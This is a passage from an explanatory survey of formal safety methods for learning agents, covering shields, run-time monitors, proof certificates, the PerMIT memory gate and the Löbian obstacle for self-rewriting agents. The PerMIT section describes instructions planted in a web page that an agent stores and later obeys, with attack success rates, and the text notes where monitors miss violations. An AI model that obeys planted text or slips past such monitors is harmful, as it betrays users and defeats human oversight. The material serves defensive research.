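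The water tank's shield has the same weakness. In the game Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent wins if the environment responds in a way the model doesn't allow. That rule is appropriate for proving a theorem about environments that fit the model, but once the shield has observed a response outside the model, it permits every action.

Fulton and Platzer stress that verification gives confidence only if reality matches the verified model. A run-time monitor checks this by comparing each measured change with the changes the model allows. After a tenth of a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the car should have slowed to 19.5 m/s, but with the weak brakes it is still doing 19.6. An accurate speed sensor would reveal the difference immediately, but if the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the monitor has to wait longer. After a full second the difference is clear, because the car is doing 16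 m/s instead of 15, but by then it has travelled 18 metres.

When the monitor detects a violation, Fulton and Platzer's agent stops trying to be efficient and tries to learn how to get back to conditions that the model covers. They proved that their method of using verified control in a learning system preserves the safety guarantees. They tested several versions in a simple model of adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead, and reported that the agents kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning. This test is narrow, and recovery after a violation depends on what the agent learns in time.

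The monitor also has to get its evidence early enough. If the car in the example brakes for the first time at 40.8 metres, detecting the weak brakes doesn't help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. A brake test at 100 metres would leave enough room to switch to a lower value of B.

### Shields that improve with measurement

Engineers could prevent this crash by always assuming very weak brakes, but with B = 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s would need 70 metres of clear road ahead before it could accelerate, even on a dry road. Feng and colleagues avoid this unnecessary caution by proving the shield safe for a whole family of models. The proof contains bounds on the unknown quantities, and the shield fills in better values for these bounds as the agent takes measurements.

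In one version of the train example, the driver commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the shield starts with the bounds θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.5, a command to brake at 5 m/s² slows the train by at least 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.5 m/s², so it needs at most about 57 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements later show that θ ≥ 0.95 and φ ≤ 0.15, the guaranteed braking rate rises to 4.6 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 43 metres. Designers have to prove that tighter bounds cannot turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

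Because measurements are noisy, a new bound may be wrong. The designers set a safety budget, the total probability of failure they will accept, and each new bound uses up part of it. If the shield accepts ten bounds with a 10⁻⁸ chance of error each, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 10⁻⁷. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving, but the agent can continue safely with the ones it has. The main theorem is that a run starting in a safe state stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget, as long as the environment fits the assumptions.

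The agent can also learn how to use the budget. Averaging n equally good readings divides the noise by √n, but on a track with a changing slope, readings from further back give less information about the current position. The agent may choose which readings to combine, but only before it sees their values. Otherwise it could take twenty readings, keep the most favourable one and get an overly optimistic bound.

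Feng and colleagues compared an adaptive shield with a fixed one and with no shield. The table gives average scores after training, and the number of crashes during training without a shield. Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes.

| Task | Score, no shield | Crashes, no shield | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
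| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The robot had to find a bridge using a lamp that lit only its immediate surroundings. It never learned to cross with a fixed shield, because the shield got no information about where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

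The absence of crashes follows from the theorem because the simulated worlds satisfied its assumptions. These experiments are good evidence about the downsides of shielding, but they can't show whether a real track is regular enough to satisfy the shield's assumptions.

### Environments with chance events

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable failure, however small the chance. If almost every action carries a tiny chance of such a failure, the shield blocks almost everything. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that only have to keep the probability of failure below a limit.

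A common shortcut is to block actions that are much riskier than the safest alternative. Heck and colleagues point out that this guarantees nothing, because permitted risks can accumulate. If the limit is 10%, the shield might allow two actions with a 6% risk each, but an agent that takes both fails with a probability of almost 12%.

They also proved that no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe action and a bad action that always ends in failure, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room fails half the time, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails. When an agent in room 1 chooses the bad action, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in room 2. A shield that permits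 the bad action in both rooms therefore can't guarantee the limit, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with a safe policy.

A safe shield therefore has to choose which safe policies to block. The most cautious of the new shields assumes the worst about every path the agent didn't take, and in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Another uses recorded choices to permit risky actions step by step while the total risk stays within the limit. It blocks much less and keeps the full guarantee, but it may need a very large record. All these shields require a correct model of the environment, including its probabilities.

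*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses environments where the probabilities are unknown. The system trains one policy for the task and a backup policy whose only goal is to avoid violations. The shield permits an action if the agent could take it, switch to the backup policy and still keep the probability of ever violating the requirement within that step's allowance. The allowances for all steps may not add up to more than the overall limit. For a limit of 1% over 100 steps, for example, each step gets 0.01%.

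The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designers know:

- If they know the exact probabilities, the limit holds from the start of training.
- If the system estimates the probabilities from data, the guarantee is statistical.
- If the system learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the theory guarantees only that its estimates eventually become accurate.

The results matched this theory in small problems. A version with neural networks reduced violations, but its guarantee holds only if the learned model gives accurate probabilities. An agent without any prior information about danger can't reliably avoid its first accident. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise argue that some approximate model of which actions are unsafe is necessary.

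### Lost performance and states with no safe action

Shields reduce performance mostly because of what their designers don't know. In Feng and colleagues' aircraft task, an intruder either follows the collision-avoidance rules or might do anything. The fixed shield lowered the score from 6.7 to 4.5, while the adaptive one lowered it only to 6.6. The adaptive shield can stop assuming the worst once the evidence shows that the intruder is following the rules.

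Road traffic would be much harder to model. If the model allows every other car to swerve at any moment, no action in dense traffic is safe, so the shield would keep the car parked. If the model instead assumes that other drivers obey the law, the guarantee no longer holds when one of them doesn't. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated this kind of shielding mainly in small, discrete problems. Feng and colleagues model trains that move continuously, but with only a few variables.

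Shielding may also reduce performance more as agents improve. A shield blocks any manoeuvre that can't be proved safe using its model, even a skilled one. Developers who compete on performance then have a reason to loosen or remove the shield, unless they can improve its model as quickly as the agent improves.

Some states have no safe action. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 35 metres left needs 40 metres to stop. It might get there because a pedestrian steps into the road, or because the model was wrong earlier. The theorem covers only runs that start in a safe state, so the designers have to decide separately what the shield should do in an unsafe one. For the car the choice is easy, since full braking reduces the speed of impact from 20 m/s to about 7, but an aircraft can't just stop. A probabilistic shield can at least fall back on the action with the lowest estimated risk, even if that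 risk exceeds the limit. Other researchers train a policy together with a proof of its safety, so it doesn't need a separate program to override it.

### Language-model agents with stored memory

A shield can also control a language-model agent's tools, the programs it uses to send messages, make payments or change files. Many agents keep notes between sessions. If an attacker hides an instruction on a web page, the agent may save it in its notes and follow it weeks later.

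*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for such agents that divides the work between two models. A protected model plans and calls tools, but it can't read text from web pages, files or tool outputs until someone has approved the text. Until then, it gets only a handle, which identifies the text without revealing it. A second model can read the stored text but can't use tools.

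Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the account number is in the agent's memory. The protected model calls the payment tool with handle 7. The gate then displays the account number, its source and the user's original instruction. If the user or a verifier model accepts, the gate passes exactly that number to the tool.

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this arrangement and checked their core in Lean. Action Integrity means that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed exactly, or one the user has approved, character for character, for that tool.

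Reasoning Integrity limits how stored text can influence the agent's behaviour. It compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting conditions, typed inputs, timetable and random choices. The untrusted text may differ in any way. The theorem is

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂),

where DT is the full record of what the gate displayed and what the user or verifier decided, and Beh is the sequence of the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. If the planted text doesn't change anything in that record, it can't change what the agent does.

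Both theorems hold for every strategy the protected model might follow, and for runs of any length. They therefore still hold after the model is updated, just as the car's theorem still holds after its policy is updated.

### What Lean did not check

The Lean proofs cover a mathematical model of the system with a single user. Jiang and colleagues proved several extensions only on paper, including how groups of operations fit into a complete run. Lean also can't confirm that the software in use follows the model. The theorems assume that the system labels the source of every text correctly, never alters stored text and displays it faithfully. They don't cover leaks through timing or an attacker who takes over the gate itself. When the paper appeared, outsiders had to request the Lean files to repeat the check.

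The tests used Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory. As many as 80% of the attacks succeeded against some ordinary memory systems without a defence. With a language model as PerMIT's verifier, none succeeded on any of four models. With a gate that accepted everything, up to 10% succeeded, so separating the two models seems to provide much of the protection by itself.

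The effect on usefulness varied. With one common type of memory and no defence, GPT-5.4 scored 99 out of 100 on ordinary memory tasks, and 20% of the attacks succeeded. When PerMIT was added, with GPT-5.4 acting as its own verifier, no attacks succeeded but the score fell to 79. Kimi-K2.5's score rose from 54 to 89 in the same comparison, but PerMIT also retrieves text differently, so the gate may not have caused the rise. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested attackers who keep rewriting their text until the verifier accepts it.

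PerMIT also lets users share memory. Once enough of them have approved an entry, others can use it without a new check. Under one set of assumptions about reviewers' accuracy, the paper puts the chance that a harmful entry passes at no more than 0.9% per attempt. Lean hasn't checked this part, and the risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. That is a concern because in each experiment with communities of up to 90 agents, all the reviewers came from a single family of models. None of 12 planted attacks got through, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a success rate as high as about 22%.

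### Permitted calls and the meaning of text

PerMIT's rules are suitable for proof because a program can check them exactly. It can compare two strings, look up where a text came from and check whether the user approved it for a particular tool, but not whether the user was right to approve it. If an attacker has replaced the account number on the invoice and the user approves it, the money goes to the attacker even though Action Integrity holds.

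Even careful approval can let through a payment the user never intended. Suppose a user approves an account number for a £20 refund, and later types 5,000 as the amount of a different payment. The agent could send £5,000 to the first account without asking again, because the user has authorised each value separately. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an approval isn't tied to a task, a time or the other values in the same call. They describe a rival system, TMA-NM, in which each approval is valid once, for one specific action. This rule prevents such a payment and is just as suitable for proof, but it interrupts the user more often. A user who has to approve dozens of payments a day may stop reading the requests, and the researchers haven't yet measured how much effort the gate requires from users.

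A requirement about meaning is much harder to state. The same words, "Please use our new account from now on", could come from an honest supplier or a fraudster. Nobody has a formula that separates the two cases, so nobody can prove that an agent never acts on a fraudulent message. Developers use written rules and other models to judge such texts. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that for any finite set of guardrails some prompt makes the AI disregard them.

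Engineers can still limit the damage when a judgement is wrong. They could prove that the agent never pays more than £100 a day without fresh approval, or that it pays only accounts on a fixed list. Such a rule limits the loss from a fraudulent message even if the agent treats the message as genuine. It works because payments go through a tool that counts the money, but no tool measures a harm as broad as injury to people.

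## Policies learned together with a proof certificate

A shield corrects a policy's actions while the policy runs. The alternative is to train the policy until it is proved safe without a shield. A training program produces a policy and a certificate, which is a function on states that implies the policy is safe if it satisfies certain conditions. A separate checker then either confirms that the conditions hold or returns a state where one fails. If one fails, training continues with that state as an extra example.

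### Barrier functions for predictable systems

The simplest certificates apply to predictable systems, where the current state and action determine the next state. A barrier function B gives each state a number and satisfies three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the policy's next action.

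A system that meets these conditions never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs, and the proof only has to cover one step at a time.

The car from the previous section has a simple barrier function B, which is its stopping distance minus its distance to the obstacle. At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s² and 43 metres of clear road, B is 40 − 43 = −3. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the gap, so B stays at −3. Any policy that always brakes fully before B rises above 0 is therefore safe without a shield.

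Engineers use a related certificate, a Lyapunov function, to show that a system settles into a desired state. The function's value must fall at every step until the system reaches that state. Nobody can write such a function by hand for a complicated policy, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Marzari and colleagues point out that someone must still prove that this second network meets the certificate's conditions everywhere.

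### Bounding the chance of failure

A gust of wind or a slipping wheel can push a system towards danger even if its policy is good. Usually no barrier function exists for such a system, because its value could rise at any step. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, only require the value to fall on average. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, proves that the system reaches a target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p. It is a function V with four properties:

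- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its average value after the next step is lower by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 99%, V has to be at least 100 in every unsafe state. Let q be the chance that V ever reaches 100, and stop each run when that happens or when the system reaches the target. The average of V over all runs starts at no more than 1 and can't rise. When the runs have stopped, V is at least 100 in a fraction q of them and at least 0 in the rest, so the average is at least 100q. Therefore 100q ≤ 1, and the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

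The runs stop, because V can't keep falling by an average of ε per step without becoming negative. A run takes at most 1/ε steps on average, so at least 99% of runs reach the target safely.

Suppose a robot stands on a narrow path with its charger three steps behind it and a cliff seven steps ahead. It heads for the charger, but its wheels slip, so each step takes it towards the charger with probability ¾ and towards the cliff with probability ¼. Let k be the number of steps from the start towards the cliff, and let V = 2ᵏ. V is 1 at the start and 128 at the cliff, and its average after one step is

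¼ × 2V + ¾ × V/2 = 0.875V.

V therefore falls on average everywhere, and the chance of going over the cliff is at most 1 in 128. The true chance is about 1 in 2,300. A better certificate, V = 2.9ᵏ, proves a bound of about 1 in 1,700, so the bound depends on the certificate as well as the policy.

### The learner and the checker

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks. They first train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner then adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample states. The checker searches the whole state space for violations and adds any it finds to the samples. Only the checker has to be correct, as with Lean's kernel in the Signal proofs. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", which doesn't mean the policy is unsafe.

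There are infinitely many states, so the checker tests the average decrease on a grid and demands a safety margin. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, V must fall on average by more than τK at each point, where

K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π measure how steeply V, the system's motion and the policy can change. If they are 10, 1 and 2, then K is 40, and an average decrease of 0.1 requires τ to be below 0.0025.

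Such a grid quickly becomes too large as dimensions are added. With points 0.0025 apart, a range 3 units wide needs about 1,200 points in one dimension, 1.44 million in two, and about 2 trillion in four. A computer that checks a million points per second would finish the two-dimensional grid in under two seconds and the four-dimensional grid in about 24 days.

The 2022 experiments covered three two-dimensional tasks: controlling a simple linear system, balancing a pendulum upright, and steering a vehicle around two obstacles. The highest success probabilities the method proved within the three-hour limit were 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%, respectively. These were the first such guarantees for general systems over unlimited time, but the guarantee for the vehicle task still allows failure in almost one run in ten.

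A second experiment started with policies that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. When the researchers kept the policies fixed and trained only V, they could not prove any of the three safe. Training both together gave proven bounds of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the vehicle, but still failed for the pendulum. Joint training can therefore repair a poor policy as well as certify it. The linear system's bound is higher than in the first experiment, so the bounds may partly reflect luck in the search.

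### Higher probabilities from logarithms

Guaranteeing a higher probability of success requires a steeper V. For a probability of 99.9999%, V must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least 1,000,000 in the unsafe ones. If the two regions are one unit apart, the slope must reach almost a million somewhere between them, so K is very large and the grid has to be extremely fine.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a network to represent the logarithm of V instead. This gives the network a gentler slope, since the logarithm rises only from about 4.6 to 13.8 as V rises from 100 to a million. The condition on the average decrease becomes harder to satisfy, but in practice the gentler slope outweighs this. They also compute tighter limits on each network's steepness and refine the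 grid only where a check fails.

They ran each task ten times on one computer with a graphics card, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. The table compares their average times with those of their own version of the older method. All the tasks have two dimensions.

| Task | Older method, 80% guarantee | New method, 99.9999% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 88 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | Not solved | 175 seconds |
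| Pendulum | 721 seconds | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 252 seconds | 137 seconds |

This makes the guarantee much stronger, but it doesn't remove the growth with dimension. Badings and colleagues looked for the limits of their method on tasks with three and four dimensions, whereas the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs.

These proofs treat time as a series of steps. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous time, so the guarantee also covers the moments between checks, when something could still go wrong in the ACAS Xu analysis.

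### When the model is wrong

All of these certificates need equations for the system's motion and the distribution of its random disturbances. If the robot's wheels slip half the time instead of a quarter, it no longer moves towards the charger on average, and the proof no longer applies.

The monitor in the previous section could compare a single braking step with its model. With random disturbances, V can rise at any one step even if the certificate is valid, so a monitor has to collect evidence over many steps. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) do this in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* with an imaginary betting account that starts at 1. If the robot is expected to slip on a quarter of its steps, a typical bet multiplies the account by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a step forward. At that slip rate, these changes average out to no gain. If the robot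 actually slips on half of its steps, the account typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps, and the monitor raises an alarm. While the certificate is valid, the chance of the account ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, by the same argument that limited the chance of V reaching 100.

The monitor therefore has a proven limit on false alarms, but it can miss real violations. In one test, a controller lost 5% of its corrective signal, which violated the certificate's condition at every step. Each of the three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. With a 20% loss, all three raised an alarm in every run, but typically only after 1,300 to 2,300 observations, which would be far too late to prevent a crash in a car with weak brakes. Giacobbe and colleagues leave connecting the alarm to a shield or a repair procedure for future work.

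### Guarantees from sampled episodes

Often nobody has equations for the system. Researchers can then run the policy many times and prove a statistical bound like the simple testing bound, but for a whole region of states. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) finds this region using scenario optimisation, which fits a boundary around the safe states seen in sampled episodes.

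Because the boundary is fitted to the same episodes that serve as evidence, the bound has to be more cautious than for a fixed test. Let m be the number of adjustable values in the boundary, N the number of episodes and k the number of bad episodes that the fit may ignore. The theorem they use limits the chance of a violation to ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

C(k + m − 1, k) × Pr[at most k + m − 1 violations in N episodes at rate ε] ≤ δ,

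where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 1,000 episodes, no bad ones and δ = 0.001, one adjustable value gives a bound of about 0.7%, the same as a simple test. Ten adjustable values raise it to a little over 2%.

Prashant and Easwaran tested two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking with a four-legged robot. They compressed each screen image into a short list of numbers and used those numbers to fit a strict and a loose safety boundary. They then trained the policy further from starting points that tend to lead to states between the two boundaries, where its safety was most uncertain. Using 1,000 episodes, they report that the range for the probability of a violation narrowed from 21–48% to 10–15% for the pole, and from 11–41% to 9–18% for the walking robot. The same amount of extra ordinary training left ranges of 21–43% for the pole and 20–45%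 for the robot.

These figures may be too optimistic. The paper's bounds come from a shorter formula that omits the factor C(k + m − 1, k). For ten adjustable values and 50 bad episodes out of 1,000, the shorter formula gives about 9%, but the theorem's full formula gives about 13%.

Even a correct bound of this kind is much weaker than the certificates above. Sampling needs no equations, but matching a 99.9999% guarantee would take millions of episodes without a failure.

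It also assumes that episodes in deployment come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, under the same policy. This assumption is the one most likely to fail for a learning agent, although Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. Different weather or a new kind of obstacle would break it. Updating the policy would too, because a policy's actions determine which states it meets. If a delivery robot learns to take a shortcut, a thousand safe episodes in the main corridor are weak evidence that it will be safe around the forklifts on the shortcut.

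### After the policy changes

A certificate or statistical bound applies to only one version of the policy. Versions produced during training have no guarantee until the checker accepts one, so an agent trained this way in the real world could have an accident before then. Engineers can avoid this by training in a simulator, or by keeping the last accepted policy in use until a new one passes.

A small policy update sometimes doesn't need a new check. Suppose that in every state, V falls on average by 0.05 more than its condition requires. If L_V is 10 and L_f is 1, changing an action by η changes the next value of V by at most 10η, so any update that changes every action by less than 0.005 keeps the certificate valid. But several small updates can together use up this margin, so engineers have to measure each change from the last version they checked.

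A similar argument works for sampled episodes. If an update changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 0.1% at each step, the old and new policies behave identically in at least 90% of 100-step episodes. A policy proven to fail at most 5% of the time could then fail up to 15% of the time after the update. This bound is valid but often too loose to be useful, and a fresh sample would usually give a better one.

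Larger updates require repeating the check. Repeated statistical checks must share a budget for errors, as the adaptive shield's measurements do.

### Agents that learn a model they can verify

An agent that enters a new environment also needs a way to revise the model its proof relies on. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that the agent learn a world model that a verifier can analyse, and that verification continue throughout learning. This is a vision paper and reports no experiments.

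One part of this approach that already exists is safe policy improvement, which keeps every world model that fits the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one in all of them. Suppose the current policy causes a collision in 1% of runs in each of three plausible models, and a new one would cause collisions in 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The method rejects the new policy because it causes more collisions in the third model, even if that model is unlikely. The agent can then collect data that could rule out the third model. The guarantee of improvement depends on the true environment being among the plausible models.

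According to Delgrange, this method works for small problems with a fixed dataset, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general environments. Researchers have recently proved similar theorems for deep learning, but they don't yet have practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions. They can also measure how far a simplified model departs from the real environment, although current estimates are cautious and usually assume the data don't change. Delgrange wants agents to update these estimates as they learn, so that a verifier can mark the delivery robot's untested shortcut as uncertified.

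The most ambitious part of the proposal deals with unfamiliar situations. A language model would write a small program describing the new environment, a verifier would check it against a formal requirement, and the language model would revise it in response to any counterexample. Delgrange notes that the generated programs may be inconsistent. Even a consistent program can describe the environment wrongly, and only further observation can reveal the error.

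In Delgrange's warehouse example, a corridor is blocked, and the language model rewrites both the program and the requirement. The verifier can then prove that the robot meets the new requirement, but not that the warehouse's owner would have agreed to the change. If the original requirement kept robots out of an area where people work, the new one might let robots in.

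## Agents that rewrite themselves: the Löbian obstacle

In the previous section, a checker accepted or rejected each new policy, and training never changed the checker. But an agent might be able to replace all its code, including its proof checker, or build a successor. It then has to decide whether the new program is safe, and the new program will later face the same decision about its own replacement. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what the first agent can prove about this chain of programs.

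### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is useful. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the total reward it can expect in its remaining lifetime. For each candidate rewrite, it looks for a proof that

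u(switch now) > u(keep searching).

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself when it finds a proof that switching to new code now would earn more expected reward than continuing to search. The value of continuing includes every rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose the current candidate would gain 10 units of reward, and a better one would gain 15, but the delay in finding it would lose 7. Waiting would yield only 8, so the machine should switch now. Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, however large.

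The search is also far too slow to run. It gives longer proof methods a smaller share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a method 20 instructions long gets a share of 10⁻²⁰. If that method would find the proof in one second on its own, the search could need about three trillion years.

Some rewrites would have easy proofs. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher. The new program will find the same proofs as the old one, but sooner, so the machine doesn't have to show that those proofs can be trusted. But the machine can replace its whole source code, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *AI reflection problem*. If the new code will find and act on proofs that the old code would never have found, the machine has to show that acting on them leads to good results.

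### How trust in proofs leads to a proof of everything

Fallenstein and Soares studied this problem in *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New report* (2015). "Vingean" refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent can't predict everything a smarter successor will do, because it would then be as smart as the successor. So it can't check the successor's actions one by one, and has to reason about them in general terms.

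Suppose the parent reasons in a theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof. The successor takes an action a only if T proves that a is safe. Write S(a) for "a is safe" and □φ for "T proves φ". Proofs are strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so T can express □φ as a statement of arithmetic and reason about it. To approve the successor in general, the parent has to prove, for every action a, that

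□S(a) → S(a).

Anyone who trusts a theory T believes that if T proves a sentence φ, then φ is true, which is written □φ → φ. But by Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T also proves φ.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's earlier theorem that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Let φ be the sentence "opening the floodgate is safe", and suppose T proves □φ → φ.

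1. Add the axiom "not φ" to T, and call the result T′.
2. T′ proves that T doesn't prove φ, because □φ would imply φ, which contradicts the new axiom.
3. If T doesn't prove φ, then T′ is consistent, because any contradiction that follows from "not φ" amounts to a proof of φ in T. T′ can carry out this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent.
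5. So "not φ" leads to a contradiction in T, which means that T proves φ.

The argument doesn't depend on what φ means, so a parent that could prove □S(a) → S(a) for every action a could prove every action safe, including opening the floodgate above a town. The Löbian obstacle is that if T is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the parent can't prove this implication for every action and so can't approve the successor.

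The Löbian obstacle applies only to actions that the parent hasn't already proved safe. If T proves S(a), then □S(a) → S(a) follows trivially, but a parent that had to prove every action safe in advance would have little use for a smarter successor.

The obstacle makes agents overcautious. In the toy problem of *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, each agent in an infinite sequence can continue, quit or explode. If no later agent will explode, the right choice is to continue. Every agent uses the same theory T and acts on whatever T proves. To rule out a later explosion, an agent must therefore show that T proves nothing false, but T can't prove even its own consistency. An agent that demands proof quits, even if no later agent would have exploded.

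### Successors with weaker theories

A parent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent that uses T₃ from approving one that uses T₂, because the assumption added in T₃ is about T₂, not about T₃ itself.

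But the T₂ agent can approve only a T₁ agent, which can approve only a T₀ agent, which can't approve any successor of this kind. Starting with T₁₀₀ allows a hundred generations of successors. If each agent replaced itself after a second, the line would end in less than two minutes. Later agents can also prove less, although they were built to improve on earlier ones.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for something better in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that reason as it does, so the pattern can repeat indefinitely.

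One solution from this line of work is an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is weaker than truth, but it is enough for simple safety properties. Suppose the successor's theory proves that a simulated tank never overflows, but the tank overflows at step 500. The overflow could also be proved in that theory by computing the first 500 steps, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore can't prove a false claim of this kind.

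The same trick fails if the goal is for something to happen eventually. Suppose someone has to press a button at some point, and each agent in the sequence proves that its successor will make sure it gets pressed. Each agent then leaves the button alone, and nobody ever presses it. The two helicopter components that could each wait forever for the other's message had the same problem.

In another solution, all the agents share one theory, which mentions an unspecified number κ. If a successor proves its plan safe for κ steps, the parent may conclude only that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps. The theory no longer gets weaker from one generation to the next, but its guarantees cover a finite period of unspecified length. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the problem only partly solved, and described their extension to uncertain environments as very crude.

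Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this work two years later and divided the agent in two. A "suggester" can propose actions by any method, and a "verifier" carries out a proposal only if it comes with a suitable proof. This lets the suggester become much more intelligent without anyone having to analyse it. But the verifier still has to approve future verifiers, so it still faces the obstacle. They also doubted that real agents would ever act on formal proofs alone, and used proof mainly as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Their broader research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists Vingean reflection as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents.

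### Reflection in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented part of this theory in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, one of a family of proof assistants based on the logic HOL, to build a mathematical model of HOL, which let them infer φ from "HOL proves φ".

This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a certain extremely large infinite set exists, which HOL can't prove. The assumption lets HOL4 prove that plain HOL is sound, but not that HOL with the assumption added is sound. To approve a whole series of successors, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of ever larger sets.

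A machine checks every step, so nobody has to rely on an informal argument about self-reference, where mistakes are easy to make. But the trusted base now includes assumptions about enormous infinite sets, which many mathematicians accept but no experiment can test. The result is a tool for proofs about self-replacing systems, and Fallenstein and Kumar didn't use it to build a capable agent.

### Probabilities instead of certainty

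The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that comes closer. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them every day. The probabilities act as prices in a market, set so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the reasoner kept underrating its own later opinions, a trader could exploit the pattern. Roughly, for a later day m,

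P_today(φ | P_m(φ) ≥ p) ≳ p.

If the reasoner learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement about 90% now. It can therefore rely on a better-informed version of itself without proving that this version is always right.

This holds only in the long run. The theorem allows errors on any finite number of early days, and the agent might choose its successor on one of them. The method is also far too slow for practical use, and it concerns beliefs, whereas a successor also needs goals. Demski and colleagues address the choice of actions. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own properties. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before receiving its evidence.

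*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that there was never a real problem, because an agent that uses a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that its theorems are true, whichever agent proves them. This fairly describes how people use mathematics, but a program can act on such a belief only if its designers turn it into a rule. Adding that rule to T produces a stronger theory, and Löb's theorem applies to it too. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T, but still can't approve one that also uses the new rule.

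### A fixed checker outside the agent

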